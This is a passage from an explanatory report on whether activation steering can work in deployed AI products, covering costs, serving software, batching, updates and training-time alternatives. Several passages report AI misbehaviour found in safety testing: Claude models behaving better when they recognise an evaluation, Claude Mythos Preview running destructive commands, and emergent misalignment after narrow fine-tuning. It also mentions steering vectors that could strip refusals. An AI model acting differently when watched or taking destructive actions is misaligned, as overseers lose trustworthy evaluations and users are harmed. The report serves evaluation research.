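MANCELLE-3B is a weak model by current standards. It solved 14% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, about the same as the fine-tuned Pythia model but far below Qwen's 69%. The researchers attribute its small deficits against Pythia to repeating the training data nearly ten times, which they did partly because labelling takes a lot of compute. Labelling took 5–10% of their compute. Labelling enough fresh text to avoid repetition would have taken about half as much compute as pretraining.

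## What would steering need to work in a deployed product?

Steering adds little to the cost of running a model, and free software already supports it on busy servers. Making it dependable is harder, because a company needs access to the model's hidden states, separate settings for different users, new steering directions whenever the model changes, and tests on long tasks as well as short answers. Few companies have tried to sell steering, and the clearest example of a major developer using it is in testing models before release.

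### Who has offered steering?

| Example | Kind | Date | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude | Public demonstration | May 2024 | Ended after 24 hours |
| Ember, from Goodfire | Hosted service for developers | December 2024 | Deprecated by February 2026 |
| Steered tests of Claude | Internal testing | September 2025 | Repeated on later models |
| EasySteer, vLLM-Lens, vLLM Hook | Free add-ons for serving software | 2025–26 | Available |
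| DwarfStar 4 | Free program for running one open model | May 2026 | Available, with basic steering |

Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* made the commercial case for steering in November 2024. A business with ten kinds of customer could adjust a few features for each instead of maintaining ten prompts, and users could have sliders for how concise or technical the replies are. Steering could also be conditional. In one example, a customer service chatbot offers bigger discounts when the model detects that the customer is angry. Customers who found out would then have an incentive to write angrily.

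Goodfire launched Ember the following month. It let developers work with the features of Llama 3.3 70B over the internet, and its early users included the Japanese company Rakuten and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. By February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated the service, meaning developers should no longer rely on it. The company wasn't short of money, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that month that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

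Goodfire now sells a platform called Silico. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises it for diagnosing faults in a model and improving its training, offers access on request, and doesn't mention a hosted steering service. The company seems to have moved from changing models while they run to changing how developers build them. It gave no reason for deprecating the old service, so the shift is weak evidence that steering failed commercially. Developers can still use the autoencoders that Goodfire released in January 2025 for the two Llama models, but must run the models themselves.

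DwarfStar 4 is for people who do exactly that. It runs DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a strong open model, and has steering built in. According to DS4's *Directional Steering*, a steering file contains one direction of 4,096 numbers for each of the model's 43 layers, which comes to about 0.7 megabytes. The program edits the output y of a layer's components before the layer adds it to the hidden state:

y ← y − s(v · y)v

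Setting s to 1 removes y's component along v, and setting s to −1 doubles that component. If y contains 2 units of the concept, s = −1 raises this to 4, but if y contains none, the amount stays at zero. The edit can therefore strengthen a concept that a layer is already writing but, unlike ordinary vector addition, can't introduce an absent one.

In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, Goedecke describes the steering in DwarfStar 4 at release as very rudimentary and says a prompt could reproduce its verbosity example. He says the big chat products have no panel of steering controls because their developers can train a model to behave as they want, and most users can get what they want by asking.

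### Testing models before release

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than it would with real users. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) describes experiments that look for this problem by using steering to suppress the model's internal representation of being evaluated, then repeating safety tests, including some with multi-turn conversations. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that the model had become more aware of evaluations late in its training, and that autoencoder features related to evaluations had become active more often.

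Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reported "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with harmful system prompts and with misuse. Results on other tests changed little. The ordinary tests may have made the model look slightly safer than it is. Alternatively, Anthropic suggests that the model recognises misuse partly by noticing when something resembles a test. If so, suppressing this awareness would remove a protection that the model also has in real use.

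Anthropic also used steering to investigate why Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless actions, such as running destructive commands. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of that assessment, reports that amplifying directions for positive emotions, such as being relaxed, made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Amplifying frustration or perfectionism had the opposite effect. Anthropic also found that, in runs without steering, positive emotion was high and rigour was low just before destructive actions. Finding the same pattern in ordinary runs is better evidence than steering alone, but weaker than removing the emotion and seeing whether the action changes.

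Steering has to be much more reliable in a product than in testing. Researchers can try many strengths, discard replies that turn into nonsense, and learn something even from an edit that works only some of the time. In a product, the bad replies reach customers, and good replies to other requests don't make up for them.

### How Goodfire's tool compared with a prompt

Auto Steer, the part of Goodfire's service closest to a finished product, let a developer type a request such as "be funny" and get back a set of feature edits. It generated examples with and without the behaviour, looked for autoencoder features that distinguished them, and searched for good values for those features.

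An independent researcher tested Auto Steer on 8B and 70B Llama models in January 2025. It did no better than a simple instruction on most goals and lowered coherence by about 0.6 points on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4o mini used this scale to score the replies for both behaviour and coherence. Of the 30 prompts for each goal, 20 covered general subjects, five suited the goal and five made it harder to achieve.

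Combining Auto Steer with an instruction gave the strongest behaviour, a gain of about 0.4 points, but with a similar loss of coherence. On the 70B model, Auto Steer also did worse than a simpler procedure in which Llama picked three features from a list of ten and set their strengths.

An average loss of 0.6 could mean that every reply became slightly worse, or that 15% of replies fell from 5 to 1 and the rest were unaffected (0.15 × 4 = 0.6). The second would be much worse for a product, and some replies did become incoherent. When the researcher steered the 8B or 70B model to be more creative and asked for a story about a magical forest, one reply began "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas" and continued in the same way.

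The test took about a week, and the researcher calls its numbers directional. It covered only one early tool, which no longer seems to be available. But the tool selected features and steering strengths automatically, as a product for ordinary developers would have to, and it performed worse than a one-line instruction.

### What does steering cost to run?

A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion operations per token, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. If each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers, adding a ready-made vector at one layer takes 4,096 additions per token, or about one for every four million operations the model already performs.

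Reading autoencoder features is more expensive. To find out how active each of 65,536 features is, the encoder multiplies the hidden state by 65,536 directions of 4,096 numbers each:

65,536 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 537 million operations

Computing every feature's activity adds about 3% to the model's computation, or about 13% with 262,144 features. An operator who wants to clamp only one feature can often avoid this by computing just that feature's activity f, which takes about 8,000 operations, and then adding (c − f)d, where c is the target level and d is the feature's decoder direction. This shortcut doesn't work for autoencoders that keep only the most active features, because whether one feature counts as active depends on all the others.

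Measured slowdowns are larger than the arithmetic suggests. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, added steering to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models to many users at once. They timed it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, using vectors made entirely of zeros so that steering wouldn't change the length of the replies. Compared with plain vLLM, the number of tokens generated per second fell as follows:

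| Steering | Replies up to 128 tokens | Replies up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One vector, one layer | 10% | 4% |
| One vector, all layers | 12% | 6% |
| Three vectors, all layers | 19% | 9% |

Steering 28 layers instead of one made only a small difference, so most of the delay in the first row probably comes from the software that intercepts the hidden states. Better software could reduce it. In *vLLM.hook*, Ko and Chen (2026) report that a test on Phi-3 Mini took about 2.7 seconds on vLLM with or without steering. The same test took 25.1 seconds with steering in Hugging Face's Transformers, the library many researchers use for experiments.

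Xu, Mei and colleagues say that their system makes steering "production-ready", which is a fair description of its speed. But their timing test used a vector of zeros, which can't make a reply worse, so the test doesn't show whether steered text is good enough for a product.

### Who can edit the hidden states?

Goedecke points out that only OpenAI could identify or expose steering vectors for GPT-5.5. A developer who wants steering must therefore either persuade the provider to offer it or switch to an open model, and until recently open models were usually much weaker. Goedecke thinks DeepSeek-V4-Flash may be the first open model good enough to make the switch worthwhile for many engineers.

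Providers also have a reason not to accept arbitrary steering vectors from customers, who could use them to remove a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. A provider could instead offer a short list of tested vectors, such as one for formality, but a prompt usually works for those changes too.

Running an open model doesn't guarantee access either. Serving software gets much of its speed by fixing the sequence of calculations in advance, which leaves no obvious place to insert an edit. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *vLLM Hook v1* that plain vLLM doesn't let developers change a model's activations. Their IBM plug-in adds this ability while keeping the precompiled calculations. They warn that reading or changing too many internal states can make the server much slower.

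Large models are also harder to steer because they don't fit on one chip. Servers often use tensor parallelism, which splits the calculations in each layer among several chips. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that steers the model during this split calculation, without running the model a second time. The system also limits the size of the edits and scales them separately for each layer, because strong steering can make the text less fluent.

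*vLLM-Lens*, a tool released through a UK government code repository, works with models of up to a trillion parameters. In one test, it ran three lie-detection probes on 371 examples with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes, using four machines. Anyone who can afford to run a model this large can therefore now access its hidden states. Probes only read those states, so the test doesn't show that steering would control the model well.

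### Different settings for different users

Servers process many users' requests together in a batch to use the chips more efficiently. Suppose one customer of the pet company wants thrifty advice, a second wants advice for a show dog, and a third has chosen no setting. If the server adds the thrift vector to the whole batch, all three get thrifty advice.

*vLLM-Lens* solves this by looking up where each request's tokens begin and end in the batch. If tokens 1 to 40 belong to the first customer and tokens 41 to 75 to the second, it adds the thrift vector only to hidden states 1 to 40. The batch size can change as the model runs, so it has to keep repeating the lookup. Ko and colleagues' plug-in also lets each request have its own vector, layers and strength.

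If thousands of conversations begin with the same system prompt, a server can process that prompt once and reuse the results. But steering the prompt's tokens changes what the later layers compute from them, so the server would need a separate saved copy for each steering setting. That might be manageable with ten customer types, but if every user had a slider, the server would lose much of the benefit of reuse unless it steered only the reply.

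A product can easily store one steering strength for each customer, but Fan and colleagues found that the best strength also varies between requests. Adjusting it for each request requires one of the adaptive methods, which add their own overhead and errors.

### Starting again after each update

A steering vector belongs to one version of one model. The vector, layers and strength set in Ko and colleagues' plug-in may all be wrong for the next version. Ko and colleagues cite the field's frequent updates and the arrival of new models every few weeks as a reason for wanting steering. A company can change a vector while the model is running, whereas retraining and redeploying the model would interrupt the service. But frequent model updates also mean that the company has to keep replacing its vectors.

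Finding a new direction is often quick. The method in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) takes about 15 minutes to calculate its steering signals and decide where to apply them, and needs no more memory than running the model. But a company that relies on autoencoder features must train or obtain a new autoencoder and find the right features again, since the old numbers and labels won't carry over.

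Testing a steering direction takes longer than finding it. If a company steers ten concepts and tries 14 strengths for each on 50 requests, it has 7,000 replies to generate and grade before it has checked for off-target effects or tested the model with other languages and hostile users. A company that hosts an open model can decide when to update it, but a provider whose service the company uses for steering might change the model before the company is ready.

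Goodfire observed in 2024 that its customers preferred to adjust prompts and move quickly to newer models instead of spending money on fine-tuning. Goodfire presented this as an argument for steering, but it also favors prompts over steering, since prompts carry over to a new model.

### Long conversations and tools

Most evidence about steered text comes from short replies, such as those in *AXBENCH*, which are capped at 128 tokens. A customer service chat can run to thousands of tokens, and an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks) may take dozens of steps.

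Steering can cause problems over long outputs that a short test won't reveal. The model reads its own earlier replies, so a slight overemphasis on price in the first answer becomes part of the input for the second. Turning the steering off halfway doesn't undo this, because the earlier replies are still in the input. The model could also gradually return to its usual behaviour despite the steering. McKenzie and colleagues saw Llama 3.3 70B do this abruptly, interrupting itself and starting again, but they studied single answers.

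Small failure rates also compound over many steps. If a steered agent has a 99% chance of completing each step correctly and the steps are independent, it has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing 50 in a row. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 95%. Testing one step at a time would require thousands of trials to distinguish these two per-step rates reliably.

Steering is particularly risky during tool calls because a tool may accept only exact commands, such as a date in a fixed format, and steering is poor at controlling exact wording. Steering towards a warm tone may improve a letter but could corrupt a command. The obvious precaution is to steer only the text meant for the user. DwarfStar 4's developer has since added options to switch steering off during tool calls or to apply it only after the model has finished its preliminary reasoning. Even then, steering can affect what the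 agent does if the steered text contains the plan for the next command.

Anthropic has tested steering in conversations of several turns and on agents that take actions, which shows that it can run in longer settings. But those tests were designed to reveal bad behaviour. A useful test for a product would give a steered agent and a prompted agent the same long tasks, then measure how many tasks each completes and whether the wanted behaviour lasts until the end.

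### Using the direction in training instead

A developer can avoid most of these problems by using concept directions only during training. The finished model then runs on ordinary servers without steering. Anthropic's persona vectors and a method called concept ablation fine-tuning, both from 2025, can be used this way.

A persona vector is a difference-in-means direction for a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about training language models, explains that an automatic procedure can find this vector from a written description of the trait alone. Developers can then use the vector to steer or monitor the finished model. Other researchers have made ten such vectors, two for each of psychology's five main personality dimensions, and found they could combine them.

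The same vector can help prevent a model from developing an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on customer service transcripts in which the staff flatter the customers. Fitting these examples requires 5 units of flattery, and the model supplies 1. Ordinary training would change the weights until they supplied the other 4. If the company adds 4 units of the flattery vector during training, the model can fit the examples without that change. The company then removes the vector, and in this idealised case the deployed model goes back to 1 unit.

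Adding a flattery vector during training can keep a chatbot from learning to flatter, because the vector already supplies the flattery and training changes only what is needed to fit the examples. The vector must match what the examples teach. If it covers only compliments, but the examples also teach the chatbot to agree with false claims, the chatbot will still learn to do that.

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the unwanted concept during training instead of adding it. For a direction v of length 1, the edit is

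h ← h − (v · h)v

If v is (0, 1), for example, the edit changes a hidden state of (3, 4) to (3, 0). Because this erases the second number before the later layers can use it, using that number can't improve the model's answers, so training doesn't teach the model to rely on it. The model has to fit the examples in some other way, and the developer stops making the edit after training.

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general, for example by giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Removing the unwanted concepts during fine-tuning let models learn to write insecure code without becoming misaligned. It also made them less sensitive to misleading cues in the training data, and it didn't require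 changing that data.

Both methods still depend on finding the right direction, and if the model represents a concept in two ways, the concept could still affect the output through the second. But the developer can test one finished set of weights before release, instead of testing the weights with every vector and strength a user might choose. The serving system also doesn't have to separate the edits for different requests in a batch or keep an edit active through a long conversation.

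The drawback of training is that the control is no longer adjustable. That hardly matters if the pet company wants the model to flatter none of its customers. But training can't give each customer a slider for thrift, so a company that wanted one would have to choose between a prompt and a vector for each request.
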